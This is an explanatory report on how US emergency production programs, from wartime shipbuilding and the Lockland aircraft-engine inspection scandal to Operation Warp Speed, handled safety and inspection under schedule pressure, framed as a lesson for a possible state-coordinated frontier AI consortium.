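# How emergency public-private production programs handled safety under speed pressure

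## What is a crash production program, and what kinds of safety are at stake?

A crash program is a government-coordinated effort to produce something much faster than normal, with private firms doing most of the work. The United States ran several during the Second World War, for cargo ships, aircraft engines and the plutonium in the first atomic bombs. It has used the method since, most recently for Covid-19 vaccines. The government brought money, orders and legal powers, and companies brought plants and people. Someone in each program had to decide how much testing and inspection to keep when every week mattered. A state-coordinated consortium of companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would face the same decision.

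The main American cases run from 1941 to 2021. The targets for 1942 are President Franklin Roosevelt's, as listed in the wartime pamphlet *Conversion*. The Warp Speed goal comes from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Program | Years | Public and private partners | Product | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
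| Emergency shipbuilding | 1941–45 | Maritime Commission; private shipyards | Cargo ships | 8 million tons in 1942 |
| Aircraft engines | 1941–45 | Army and Navy; Wright Aeronautical, car makers | Engines | Enough for 60,000 planes in 1942 |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | Army Corps of Engineers; DuPont and other contractors | Plutonium, enriched uranium, bombs | Before Germany; no fixed date |
| Yellow fever vaccination | 1941–42 | Army; Rockefeller Foundation | Vaccine for troops | Before troops sailed for the tropics |
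| Polio vaccination | 1955 | Public Health Service; a national charity, drug firms | Salk vaccine | Before the summer polio season |
| Swine flu vaccination | 1976 | Federal health agencies; four vaccine makers | Flu vaccine for the whole population | Before the winter flu season |
| SEMATECH | From 1987 | Defense Department; 14 chip makers | Chip-making tools and methods | Five years, later extended |
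| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–21 | Health and Defense Departments; six vaccine companies | Covid-19 vaccines | First doses by January 2021, 300 million in all |

Some of these deadlines were out of reach when officials set them. Roosevelt asked for 125,000 aircraft in 1943, but American factories never built that many in a year, and their highest total was almost 100,000 in 1944. The historian Alan Gropman writes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that through 1942 and 1943 strategists set goals well above what industry could produce. Warp Speed delivered its first doses on time, but by 31 January 2021 its companies had released 63.7 million of the 300 million. A program can do very well by ordinary standards and still be behind schedule every day, and its inspectors have to work under that pressure.

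The people pushing for speed also had a serious argument. "Speed will save lives," Roosevelt told the country in January 1942. By early February 2021, Covid-19 had killed about 449,000 Americans, according to the official count in the GAO review. An inspector who holds up a shipment for a week during such an emergency has to weigh the harm the shipment might cause against the harm of delaying it.

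SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, had no such argument. It was a peacetime race for market share, although its founders also appealed to national defense when they sought government money. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, told a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that American firms were losing share to Japanese ones and that Intel, like most of the industry, had lost money in 1986. The companies together put in $100 million a year, and the government matched it. The case is still useful because direct competitors worked together for years with public money, which is closer to an AI consortium than a shipyard filling Navy orders is. Quality was also part of what they were racing for, since Japanese plants got 98 percent of their silicon wafers through the production line while American plants managed 80 to 90. SEMATECH can therefore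 help test whether hurry by itself ruins quality, in which case the damage should appear there too, or whether the damage comes from a customer who will take anything, in which case SEMATECH should look different from the wartime programs.

### The levers that buy speed

Governments have fairly few ways to speed up production, and these methods differ a good deal in how directly they affect safety.

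Priority orders and allocation are the oldest of these tools. A priority order moves a government contract to the front of a supplier's queue. Allocation goes further, with the government deciding how much of a scarce material each user gets. In early 1942 the War Production Board stopped civilian car production (the last car left the line on 10 February), and the car industry built 455,522 of the war's 812,615 aircraft engines. International Silver, a tableware company, switched to surgical instruments and automatic rifles. Such orders don't change tests or specifications, but inspectors have the most defects to find when the work goes to people who have never made the product.

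These powers now come from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make firms accept federal contracts needed for national defense and fill them first. The Act also authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, as well as voluntary agreements with private industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Most of the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. The current expiry date is 11 December 2026, under a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding measure that became law in early September. The sections on voluntary agreements and on liability protection for firms that obey orders under the Act are among the few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production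 Act* (2025).

The government can pay to expand factories or buy products in advance. In 2020, it paid to expand vaccine factories, with the Army Corps of Engineers overseeing the work. Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, list the funding for Moderna: up to $483 million for early trials, $472 million more for late ones, and up to $1.5 billion for large-scale manufacture and delivery, which gave the government 100 million doses.

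At-risk manufacturing means making a product before anyone knows whether it works, with whoever paid for it bearing the loss if it fails. In January 2021, five of the six Warp Speed companies were manufacturing vaccines at commercial scale, but only two had an emergency use authorization (EUA), the Food and Drug Administration's permission to use an unlicensed medical product during a declared emergency. If the other vaccines had failed, their doses would have been thrown away. The risk remains financial as long as the people who decide whether to release a product aren't influenced by how much of it has already been made.

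At-risk manufacturing is one case of concurrency, which means overlapping steps that would normally be done in sequence. Vaccine companies in 2020 also overlapped the phases of their clinical trials and ran some animal studies alongside human ones. Of all the ways to speed up a program, concurrency probably affects safety most directly, because a bad result at one step arrives when the next is already under way, rather than in time to prevent it. By then staff have been hired and money spent, so stopping costs more.

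Governments also relax their own rules. In *Executive Order 9001*, Roosevelt (1941) let the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission sign contracts without advertising or competitive bids, pay in advance, and waive performance bonds, which are a contractor's financial guarantee that it will deliver what it promised. The order did not authorize contracts that paid a percentage of the work's cost, and it capped fixed fees at 7 percent of the estimated cost. Gropman reports that 5 percent was more usual and that the Army Air Forces generally paid 4. Under these fixed-fee contracts, the government also reimburses the firm's costs, in principle including the cost of redoing work. That ought to weaken the financial motive for shipping a bad part, but it doesn't remove the pressure created by a monthly delivery count.

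Relaxed antitrust rules let competitors share what they know. Moore recalled that before SEMATECH, chip companies could hardly discuss their work with each other outside certain conferences, and that new legislation changed this. The remaining tool is indemnity, a promise, usually from the government, to cover a firm's losses or legal liability. It gets reluctant companies to sign but may make them less cautious.

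### What the War Production Board did, and what it left to others

The War Production Board ran the American war economy from 1942 to 1945, and on paper it had the power to oversee quality too. The order of 16 January 1942 that created the board, quoted in *Emergency War Agencies*, a chapter of the 1945 government manual, gave its chairman control over the departments' policies on "purchasing, contracting, specifications, and construction". Eight days later, Roosevelt made the chairman's decisions final in *Executive Order 9040* (1942). The board could compel any producer to take a war order and could requisition property, and its staff grew to about 20,000.

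Its chairman, Donald Nelson, came from the retailer Sears and used these powers mainly to steer materials. In March and April 1942 he issued two orders that left the War and Navy Departments to do their own buying. The Army's order covered design, development, purchase and production. The agencies that bought the goods also inspected them. Army and Navy inspectors accepted or refused weapons and engines, and the Maritime Commission inspected the merchant ships it had ordered. The commission's inspectors worked alongside surveyors from classification societies, private bodies such as the American Bureau of Shipping that write construction rules for ships and certify that a ship meets them. The board's staff list in the 1945 manual includes dozens of divisions, from cork to printing and publishing, but none has "inspection" in its title.

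Nelson gave two reasons for staying out of military procurement. Many of his staff came from the industries that made weapons and would have been buying from their former colleagues, and he thought it would take too long to train civilians for the work. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman disagreed, and reported that many of the board's troubles might never have arisen if Nelson had taken over procurement. Gropman doubts that the Army and Navy would have let him. Neither side dwelt on how Nelson's choice affected safety. The departments that needed the engines soonest also employed the people who could refuse them. That could push the departments to accept engines too readily, but they also had a strong reason to be careful, because the Army's own pilots would fly behind those engines.

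### Four hazards that people confuse

A design is unsafe if the product does harm even when the factory makes it exactly as specified. Examples are a vaccine whose formula causes illness in some recipients and a ship whose plans put a sharp corner where the steel is under the most stress.

A product can also be unsafe because it was not made to its specification. Even if the design is sound, a plant may contaminate a batch or pass a badly machined bearing. Quality assurance is the set of procedures that catch such defects and show that a product was made to its specification. It cannot show that the specification itself is safe, so a product with a dangerous design can still pass.

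Workers can be harmed even when the product they make is sound. Plutonium can meet every purity requirement while the people who handle it take in dust, and a chip line can produce excellent wafers while its operators breathe unsafe air.

A crash program can harm the public outside the plant through its product or through what the plant releases into the air and water. This harm differs from harm to workers in consent and scale. Few people living near a secret plant agreed to the risk, and a vaccination campaign gives the product to millions of healthy people, so even a very rare injury will affect some of them.

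The four kinds of safety overlap. Design and manufacture describe where something goes wrong, while workers and the public are the people who get hurt, so a contaminated batch can be both a manufacturing failure and a public harm. Separating them is still useful because a check that works well for one can be useless for another. An inspector with a gauge and a blueprint will not find a design fault, a reviewer reading trial data will not notice a dirty filling line, and neither has any reason to check the workers' lungs. When an official says that a product "passed inspection", it is reasonable to ask which of the four the inspection covered.

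### Who does the checking

A firm's internal quality staff see the most because they are there on every shift, but their managers are responsible for output and can overrule them. A plant may also lack quality staff. For example, Warp Speed officials asked for 16 Defense Department personnel to serve as quality control staff at two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own.

A resident inspector also works inside the producer's plant, but the customer or the state employs him. He can refuse to accept the goods, which gives him a form of stop authority, the recognised power of a person or body to halt production, a trial or a release. How effective this authority is depends on whether his superiors back his refusals.

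A regulator with a veto is further removed from the program. The Food and Drug Administration does not run the factory or buy the vaccine, but a company needs its permission to put the product on the market. This distance makes the agency independent. It also means that the agency sees much of the evidence late and in documents that the applicant wrote.

Legislative investigators can call witnesses and publish what they hear, but they usually cannot stop what they are investigating. The Truman Committee began in March 1941 with seven senators and $15,000, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Truman asked the public over the radio for facts about cheating on defense contracts, and thousands of people wrote in. The committee could then learn from workers and inspectors whose superiors had ignored them. Some army officials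 called such letters "insubordination".

An outside technical board is a group of experts with no stake in the output who review the evidence and recommend what to do. In vaccine trials, this is usually an independent data and safety monitoring board, which sees the unblinded results (who got the vaccine and who got the placebo) and can recommend stopping the trial.

Liability law does not depend on inspectors, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, including those no official has thought of. But courts act only after the harm, and only when victims can trace it to a product and its maker, which is hard if the injury takes twenty years to appear or the plant was secret. Liability is also the only one of these checks that the government can remove by contract, by agreeing to indemnify the company.

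### When oversight counts as having survived

Governments in a hurry seldom abolish a check outright. More often, inspectors keep their posts and formal authority, but people stop acting on their findings. An organisation chart is therefore poor evidence of whether oversight survived. Oversight survived if the responsible person or body kept the power to stop work or publish findings, and used it despite pressure to stay on schedule. It eroded if it existed on paper but no longer changed decisions.

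The Truman Committee passes this test. After Pearl Harbor, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to dissolve it because the country was now at war. The senators refused. In June 1942, six months into the war, they publicly attacked the War Production Board, which was at the center of the war effort. They charged that its "dollar-a-year men", executives who worked for the government while still drawing company salaries, were holding back war production.

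Other cases will be harder to judge. An inspector who rejected nothing for a year may have worked in an excellent plant, or may have learned that rejecting things was pointless, and the table of results would look the same either way. A refusal, a halt or a hostile report, together with what the people in charge did next, can show which explanation is right, but if none is on record, nobody knows. A check can also survive without working, because a regulator can keep and use all its powers and still miss the fault that does the damage.

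## Why did some wartime cargo ships crack in two, and was speed to blame?

Nearly all the steel in America's wartime merchant ships met its specification, but some of the hulls still broke. At 11 p.m. on 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* lay at the outfitting dock of Henry Kaiser's yard in Portland, Oregon, a few days after its sea trials. The air was just below freezing and the wind was light. According to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding institute TWI, the deck and sides split with a bang that could be heard a mile away. The bottom plating held, and the ship folded on it, lifting the middle out of the water. The *Schenectady* was a T2, the standard tanker of the emergency program, though many accounts call it a Liberty ship. The Liberty was a slow dry-cargo ship and by far the most common type, with about 2,600 built, compared with 530 T2s.

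A second T2, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New York that spring. Navy Secretary Frank Knox convened a board of inquiry on 20 April 1943, after the head of the Coast Guard suggested one. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944) printed the board's interim report in full. Four men signed the report: the Coast Guard's chief engineer, the head of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, the vice chairman of the Maritime Commission and the chief surveyor of the American Bureau of Shipping. The last two were reviewing the work of their own organisations, which had ordered and certified the ships. The board still published sharp criticism of the shipyards in the summer of 1944, while the yards were building more than a hundred ships a month.

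### How many ships failed

Published estimates range from eight ships lost to more than 200 sunk or wrecked. The board's figures are much clearer. They come from the interim report and from the U.S. Navy Department's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947), dated 15 July 1946.

| | Interim report (to April 1944) | Final report (1946) |
|---|---|---|
| Welded ships reviewed | 2,993 | 4,694 |
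| Ships with any fracture | 432 | 970 |
| Separate fracture incidents | 577 | 1,441 |
| Ships with a complete fracture of the deck or bottom | 20 | 25 |
| Ships lost | 6 | 8 |
| People dead or missing | 10 | 26 |

About one ship in five cracked, mostly in minor ways, and about one in 190 cracked all the way across the deck or bottom. A lecture transcript that draws on the final report, *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*, divides the eight losses into four ships that broke in two and four that their crews abandoned after a fracture. The figure of 26 deaths covers only structural failures at sea, not the harm asbestos did to shipbuilders, which a later section covers.

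The larger numbers come from mixing up ships, incidents and degrees of damage. Hideo Kobayashi, in *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships*, reports that 1,031 of the 1,441 incidents happened on Liberty ships, which is easily misread as 1,031 broken ships. He also cites another author's count of 1,289 damaged Liberty ships, 233 of them sunk or seriously damaged. The 1,289 figure is larger than the board's total for all types of ship, so it cannot be a count of ships by the board's definition. The 233 figure includes both ships that sank and ships that had long cracks in their hulls. Kobayashi warns that the totals depend on how each author classified the damage and what period they covered.

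### How a hull breaks

A floating ship bends like a beam. If most of the weight is in the ends, they sag, the middle rises and the deck stretches, which naval architects call hogging. Ships crossing the ocean with no cargo and with water ballast in their end tanks were prone to hogging, and 16 of the 20 complete fractures up to April 1944 were on ships in ballast. But the pull on the *Schenectady*'s deck that night was modest. TWI gives a calculated stress of 68 newtons per square millimetre, about a third of what it takes to stretch ordinary ship steel permanently.

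Cold made that modest pull dangerous. In warm steel, the metal at the tip of a crack stretches and blunts it. Below a certain temperature, the steel hardly stretches, and the crack splits it almost like glass. Some wartime plate became brittle at temperatures that ships met in any northern winter.

A crack also needs a place where the pull is concentrated. A cargo hatch is a large hole in the deck, so the load that the missing plate would have carried goes around the hole and concentrates at the corners, most of all when they are square. In January 1944 the Liberty ship *Samuel Dexter* cracked beside one hatch in heavy weather and beside the next hatch sixteen minutes later. The Coast Guard's casualty sheet records four cracks as starting exactly in the hatch corners. The crew abandoned the ship three days later, as the cracks opened and closed an inch with each roll.

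Bad welds could also start a crack. On the *Esso Manhattan*, the fracture began in a weld that joined two deck plates and contained slag, oxide and pores.

Once a crack began to spread in a fully welded hull, nothing was likely to stop it. Riveted plates are separate pieces of metal, so a crack usually stops at the edge of a plate. Welding fuses the plates into one piece, so a crack can run through the joint and on around the ship.

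Engineers later put most of this into a formula, K = σ√(πa), where σ is the stress (the pull per unit area) around a crack and *a* is half the length of a crack that goes through the plate. K measures how severely the stress loads the crack's tip. The crack runs when K reaches the steel's fracture toughness, Kc, which drops in the cold. Setting K equal to Kc and solving for *a* gives the critical flaw size, a = (Kc/σ)²/π.

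Suppose a cold plate has a toughness of 40 MPa√m, a made-up but plausible value (one megapascal, or MPa, is one newton per square millimetre). At a stress of 70 MPa, close to that in the *Schenectady*'s deck, *a* is 0.104 metres, so the plate can tolerate a crack about 21 centimetres long. A competent inspector would find a crack that size. If a square corner triples the local stress to 210 MPa, the critical value of *a* falls to 0.0115 metres, and a crack of 2.3 centimetres is enough to cause a fracture. Tripling the stress cuts the critical length to a ninth because the length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress. Steel three times as tough would bring it back to 21 centimetres.

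The calculation is simplified, since the stress near a real corner falls quickly with distance. This drop in stress doesn't always save the ship, because the open hatch behind the crack effectively makes the crack longer.

### What haste caused, and what nobody had understood

The board blamed haste in part. The yards had adequate plans for the order of welding, which matters because weld metal shrinks as it cools. If the surrounding plates are already fixed, the joint can tear or stay under tension. But at the start of the emergency, the board found "general disregard by the yards of planned procedures" wherever these seemed to slow production. Some welded hulls cracked on the building ways before launch, which riveted hulls did not do.

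Shipyard practice improved a good deal after January 1943, when the yards had seen that ships could fracture. But in mid-1944 the board still considered the number of competent supervisors, inspectors and workers "quite inadequate", because the industry's growth, high labor turnover and the draft had largely offset the training programs. Poor welding contributed to the fractures. TWI reports that half of those in T2 tankers began in welds that were nowhere near an awkward design detail.

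It is harder to decide whether haste explains the square corners. Shipbuilders already knew to avoid sharp corners in riveted ships. But the Liberty's design came from an old British tramp steamer, according to the Senate Truman Committee's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944). Officials chose it because the plans were ready and the ship could use old-fashioned steam engines, which left the turbines and diesels for the Navy. Their biggest change was to weld a ship designed for rivets. A policy of "no changes" then kept the design fixed so that new yards could repeat it.

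Henry Kaiser's son Edgar, speaking for the Oregon Shipbuilding Corporation, told the committee that changing a ship in the middle of the production sequence could leave five or six thousand people idle. He meant conversions to troopships, but a yard manager would have worried equally about a new hatch corner. Freezing a design speeds up production, but it also repeats any mistake in the design several hundred times.

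Haste does not explain the brittle steel. Nearly all of it met the specifications, and the board had not linked the few exceptions to any fracture. The falsified steel tests described in the next section are therefore unlikely to explain the cracking as a whole. The specifications covered strength and ductility, but Kobayashi points out that a small test piece can stretch well while a large structure of the same steel breaks with almost no deformation, so a mill could do every required test honestly and still ship dangerous plate. Investigators tested notched samples from the *Esso Manhattan* and found that much of its steel was sensitive to notches and cold, although it met the existing standards.

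In Britain, the metallurgist Constance Tipper began work on the problem at Cambridge in 1943, according to her obituary in The Independent. Imperial College London's *Appendix 5 Constance Fligg Tipper Biographical Information* says that John Baker, an engineer working for the Admiralty's ship welding committee, brought her in. She established that steel has a critical temperature below which its fractures change from ductile to brittle. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper* credits her with showing that the steel was at fault rather than the welding. This somewhat understates the role of welding, because the board's final report blamed the combination of notches and notch-sensitive steel, and bad welds caused many of the notches. According to TWI, shipbuilders knew that steel of this quality was acceptable in riveted ships.

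"Nobody understood it" also needs some qualification, because metallurgists had a suitable test, but the people who wrote the specifications for ship plate didn't require it. Kobayashi traces the basic discovery to Georges Charpy, who was studying fracture before the First World War. His test breaks a notched bar with a swinging hammer and measures the energy absorbed. Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* cites later Charpy data to argue that Liberty plate was worse than other steel available at the time.

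The board's 1944 report emphasized workmanship, design details and the stresses that welding locks into a hull. By 1946, the board had named notch-sensitive steel in its first conclusion and decided that locked-in stresses did not contribute materially to the fractures. A peacetime accident supports the later view. In December 1948 the tanker *Capitan* broke in two under tow off the American coast, after the air temperature had fallen from 69°F at noon to about 35°F at midnight (21°C to 2°C). Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to small, old cracks at the deck edge, probably from knocks against a mooring post or pier. According to the covering letter to their report, the ship's workmanship and steel had met the standards of the day.

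Speed also contributed, probably most importantly, by repeating the mistake across many ships. Until about 1936, merchant builders had limited welding almost entirely to small ships and barges. The Navy had introduced it gradually since the early 1920s, kept riveted joints in selected places on its large warships, and had no disastrous failures. When the emergency came, the classification societies and the government's marine inspectors decided this was enough experience to justify welding large merchant ships throughout.

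American yards delivered 746 merchant ships in 1942, before the *Schenectady* broke. At a peacetime rate, the same cold winter would have exposed the same fault in only a handful of hulls. This was concurrency on a very large scale, with the fleet serving as the test while the yards kept building. There were some early signs of trouble: Fillmore (2018), in *The Magnitude of Deck Fracture on WWII-Era Vessels*, lists builders' drawings from January 1942 of "weather cracks" in the decks of new Great Lakes freighters, a year before the *Schenectady* broke in Portland.

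### Did the yards trade quality for speed?

Economists often use Liberty ships to study learning by doing, because the yards needed less labor per ship as they built more of them. That argument assumes that the last ship was as good as the first. To check this, Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, used contemporary records from the National Archives to assemble new data on ship quality and investment in the yards, then re-estimated the rate of learning with both included. The estimates were sensitive to the investment data, which means that some of the apparent learning was the effect of new equipment. He also found evidence that the yards achieved part of their measured productivity gains by lowering quality.

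Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Fracture*, which refers to Thompson's work, puts the share of Liberty ships that fractured at about 30 percent early in the program and 5 percent after design changes. It calls the early fractures "catastrophic", which cannot be right, because the board counted only 25 complete fractures in the whole fleet. The yards got much faster over the same period. But a yard can cut corners and still build better ships than it did a year earlier if the design has improved enough.

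Cushing's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (2016) argues that welded shipbuilding was new, that the workforce was inexperienced and that manufacturers corrected problems as they appeared. Cushing wrote it for the history blog of Kaiser Permanente, the health care organisation named after Kaiser, so he was hardly neutral. But his main evidence comes from the board, which called the overall strength of the Maritime Commission's ships "satisfactory". He also objects that the nickname "Kaiser coffins" referred to thinly armored escort carriers, and that the tanker *Pendleton*, which broke in two in 1952 and became the subject of a popular book, had run aground the year before on the same part of its hull.

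A better argument for Kaiser is that slower building would have meant fewer ships when the merchant fleet was already shrinking. By July 1942 the enemy had sunk ships faster than American yards could replace them, and the fleet had fallen from 1,375 ships when the country entered the war to slightly under 1,300. The board believed that the yards could not have built enough ships fast enough without welding. Because crews and cargoes depended on those ships, most wartime officials would probably have accepted the loss of eight hulls and 26 lives.

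This justifies welding the ships but not welding them badly. Deliveries rose from 746 ships in 1942 to 1,896 in 1943, the year the yards started paying more attention to their welding plans. New yards were also coming into full operation, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that skipping the plans had increased output much.

### Repairs while the ships kept sailing

Knox's order authorized the board to investigate and recommend, but not to halt production. But its members came from the agencies that could issue directives, and changes began before the inquiry finished. Yards rounded and reinforced the hatch corners, first on ships under construction and in new designs, then on ships already in service. The board pressed yards to follow a planned welding sequence. If production pressure forced a yard to depart from it, the board wanted the yard to draw up a new local plan rather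 than improvise. Liberty crews received instructions to spread their ballast better when conditions allowed, at almost no cost.

The most visible change was the crack arrestor. The directives for Liberty ships called for four lengthwise riveted joints in the deck amidships. On many existing ships, workers cut a slot along the deck and riveted a strap over it. The strap carries the load across the slot, but a crack that reaches the slot has no more metal to split. An arrestor does not prevent cracks from starting. The *Capitan* letter described it as "only a defensive solution", but the researchers had found no other remedy for ships already built. Workers fitted the joints as fast as military needs allowed, so some ships kept sailing without them.

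In June 1944 the board said it was too early to know whether all this would be fully effective. By 1946 it had concluded that the epidemic was under control. Its figures supported that conclusion, showing only five more complete fractures in two years even though the number of ships under review had grown by more than half. Peace probably also helped, because ships no longer had to follow convoy routes through cold, rough water.

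The steel took longer to fix. The Ship Structure Committee, a permanent research body of the Coast Guard, Navy, Army, Maritime Commission and American Bureau of Shipping, has studied ship fractures since 1946. By the early 1950s, researchers judged ship steel by the temperature at which a plate absorbed 15 foot-pounds (20 joules) in the Charpy test. They then found that the safe value varied with the alloy and heat treatment. The committee's *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) examined 16 newer cases, including brittle fractures, and warned shipbuilders against assuming the problem was over.

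## What happened to factory inspectors when output came first?

Most of the steel in the cracked ships had passed honest tests, but some tests were false at Wright Aeronautical's aircraft engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, near Cincinnati. Officials overruled or transferred Army inspectors who objected to bad parts there. Wright was a subsidiary of Curtiss-Wright, which TIME's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943) ranked as the country's second-largest war contractor, after General Motors. The plant made the R-2600, a 1,600-horsepower engine for the B-25 bomber and several Navy planes. HistoryNet, a history site, calls the R-2600 an excellent engine when Wright built it properly, so the problem was the manufacturing rather than the design.

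### How Lockland's inspectors lost their authority

Wright's Lockland plant held an "A" rating, which made the company mainly responsible for inspection and left the Army with a small staff for spot checks. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945), an internal Army history, quotes the Truman Committee as saying that such ratings were meant for plants that had proved they could make a good product, and that a highly capable man ran the company's inspection when Lockland got one. He left shortly afterwards, but the plant kept its rating.

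The remaining Army inspectors could still reject a part, but Wright could appeal to the inspector's supervisor, to an Air Forces technical adviser or to Wright Field, the Army's center for aircraft procurement. HistoryNet reports that these appeals always succeeded. Inspectors learned that rejecting parts was pointless and that they could lose their posts for it. According to the committee, the Air Forces transferred inspectors who "absolutely refused to accept material which they knew to be faulty", and others were threatened with transfer unless they accepted engines that were leaking gasoline. One inspector who wrote an honest report on the plant lost access to every Wright factory. Another who protested about rough bearings was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey", according to testimony quoted by the U.S. Senate Historical Office.

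Wright also refused to let Army inspectors use its precision instruments, saying they lacked the training. They could look at a gear but not measure its hardness, and it was an open secret in the plant that the company faked its hardness tests. The inspectors also couldn't stamp rejected parts as rejected. According to HistoryNet, this was because Wright wanted to sell those parts to commercial and foreign customers. Unmarked rejects could also end up back on the assembly line.

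*Exposing More Merchants of Death* (Adams, 1943), an article in a socialist newspaper, lists the ten practices that the committee found. Some were plainly fraud, such as forging inspection reports, falsifying test results and destroying records. Others could happen in any overstretched plant. Managers changed tolerances (the permitted errors in a part's dimensions) by word of mouth, skipped inspection steps, and bypassed the salvage committee that was supposed to decide whether a part outside tolerance was usable. Both kinds of practice had much the same effect on the engines, because afterwards nobody could tell which parts had met which standard.

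The committee reported that more than 25 percent of the plant's engines consistently failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run. This figure counts engines caught in testing, though it is often cited as the share of bad engines Wright shipped. It shows how badly the plant was building engines, and therefore how much depended on the checks that came afterwards. Engines did worse in longer tests. HistoryNet says that no randomly chosen engine had completed the 150-hour quality test since 1941, and that one failed after 28 hours.

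Three engines that were crated and ready to leave provided better evidence about shipping. One lacked the wire that locks a gear in place, another had corroded cylinders, and the third had a dead magneto (the device that supplies the spark) and a gear with a broken tooth. Curtiss-Wright's president, Guy Vaughan, told the committee that he did not consider the engines defective.

Nobody knows how many people the engines killed. Truman said he had no doubt that "a lot of kids in training planes" had died, and the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII* repeats the claim that student pilots died as a committee finding. HistoryNet describes some deaths as almost certain, but points out that nobody could tie a particular crash to a faulty R-2600 and that the engine never powered a trainer.

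### The Army investigates its own inspectors

Some of the Army's inspectors complained to the Truman Committee in January 1943. The committee passed the complaints to Wright and the Army Air Forces, and Brigadier General Bennett Meyers investigated and reported no problems. In April, a subcommittee heard sixteen witnesses in Cincinnati. Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war for air, then sent his own board to the plant, and within about a week it reported "unsafe material" in finished engines.

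The Army then acted quickly, cutting the plant's rating from A to B on 22 April. It made Wright restore the original running time for new engines, which was twice the current one, and ordered a search for every engine the Air Forces had received from Lockland in the three months before 17 March. About 30 percent of the spare parts re-inspected were outside blueprint tolerances.

Lieutenant General William Knudsen, a former head of General Motors, led the Army's inquiry. He accepted that inspection had been careless but said the belief that many defective engines had shipped "was not substantiated". The committee called this "wishful thinking", because Wright already knew about the worst abuses when Knudsen's people arrived. The objection is fair, since Wright had had several months' notice.

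Wright blamed the complaints on "petty bickering over privileges, authority and rights". *Lockland Investigation* (sithomas, 2023), a post on an engine history forum, quotes at length a letter in which Wright engineer Arthur Nutt gave a more specific explanation. Nutt wrote that an inspector who was always in trouble had rejected a gear over a harmless spot of acid, the chief Army inspector had accepted it, and the first inspector had complained to his congressman after a transfer. There may well have been such a man, but one resentful inspector does not explain why the Army's own board found unsafe material in crated engines.

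Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson said the facts were "much less sensational" than the press had suggested, and denied that any engine "known to be defective" had gone into service. Vaughan's denial was similarly limited to parts "known to the company" to be defective. When reports are forged and tests are skipped, a company can ship many defective parts without knowing it. Patterson's actions showed more concern than his statement did. He transferred Army inspectors out of Lockland, and in July he and Lovett asked for a check of all the Wright engines built before the investigation.

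A year later the Army court-martialed three officers: Lieutenant Colonel Frank Greulich, who had run the Materiel Command's inspection section; Major Walter Ryan, the district's chief inspector; and Major William Bruckmann, the Army's resident representative at Lockland. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *Senators Called To Testify* reported that the officers were expected to argue that they had relied on their inspectors' judgment and given them chances to complain at meetings. Company technicians testified that they had falsified laboratory tests on a supervisor's orders. On 26 April 1944, the court found all three officers guilty of neglect of duty and ordered their dismissal, but acquitted them of conspiracy and of lying to the senators (The Cincinnati Enquirer, 1944).

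HistoryNet writes that the three officers ended up in the military prison at Leavenworth, and Truman liked to say he had sent "a couple of generals" there. But no general stood trial, and the Enquirer reported a sentence of dismissal, which the reviewing officers could reduce but not increase. The Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its executives for damages in July 1943 but never pursued the case, according to HistoryNet.

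### Did output fall because inspection worked again?

Lockland built 1,481 engines in April 1943 against a target of 1,800, and 829 in May against a schedule of 1,700. Later that year TIME reported that production had fallen 85 percent from its March peak and was still only one-thirteenth of the plant's planned capacity. May's output is much too high to be the bottom of an 85 percent fall, so output reached its lowest point later, after weeks of stricter inspection.

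Restored inspection probably explains the first part of the drop. Doubling the running time keeps each engine on the test stand longer, and a plant with many parts outside tolerance has to remake them or get them approved. The Air Forces insisted that there had been "no change in the standards of acceptability". If so, March's record output included some engines that never met the standard.

The rest is harder to explain. TIME reported rumors throughout the industry that undercover investigators had terrified the inspectors. A frightened inspector rejects good parts too, since nobody will blame him for it. Davis (1943), in *Sen. Truman Hits Back at N.Y. Times*, recounted with some scorn that a reporter sent by The New York Times blamed the committee's report for wrecking the plant's morale. The head of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, who needed the engines for torpedo bombers in the South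 Pacific, agreed that the irregularities had to stop but thought the loss of output was far out of proportion to them.

Truman thought Wright was holding back engines to discredit his committee. An Army inspector at the plant, Major Ainsley Stuart, also accused the company of "stalling". In July, General Echols of the Air Forces instead blamed a shortage of trained inspectors, which he said affected every fast-growing aircraft plant. Such a shortage would slow a plant as soon as it began to take inspection seriously.

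Fear, stalling and the shortage of inspectors could all have contributed by the summer. The 30 percent of spare parts outside tolerance suggests that inspectors' rejections were mostly justified, at least in the spring.

Service records later gave the Navy's view some support. The Materiel Command followed engines built between 18 January and 18 April 1943 and found that they had averaged 669 flying hours each. A second group of 100 engines, built just before 18 April, averaged more than 775 running hours. The Command judged both groups satisfactory. But the Army had ordered a search for many of the engines delivered that winter, so inspectors may have caught the worst before they failed in the air. The Command had also employed Greulich. The results make it unlikely that most Lockland engines were dangerous, but the committee had not alleged that, and they provide little evidence about the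 few engines that left the plant with broken gears.

### False tests of steel and wire

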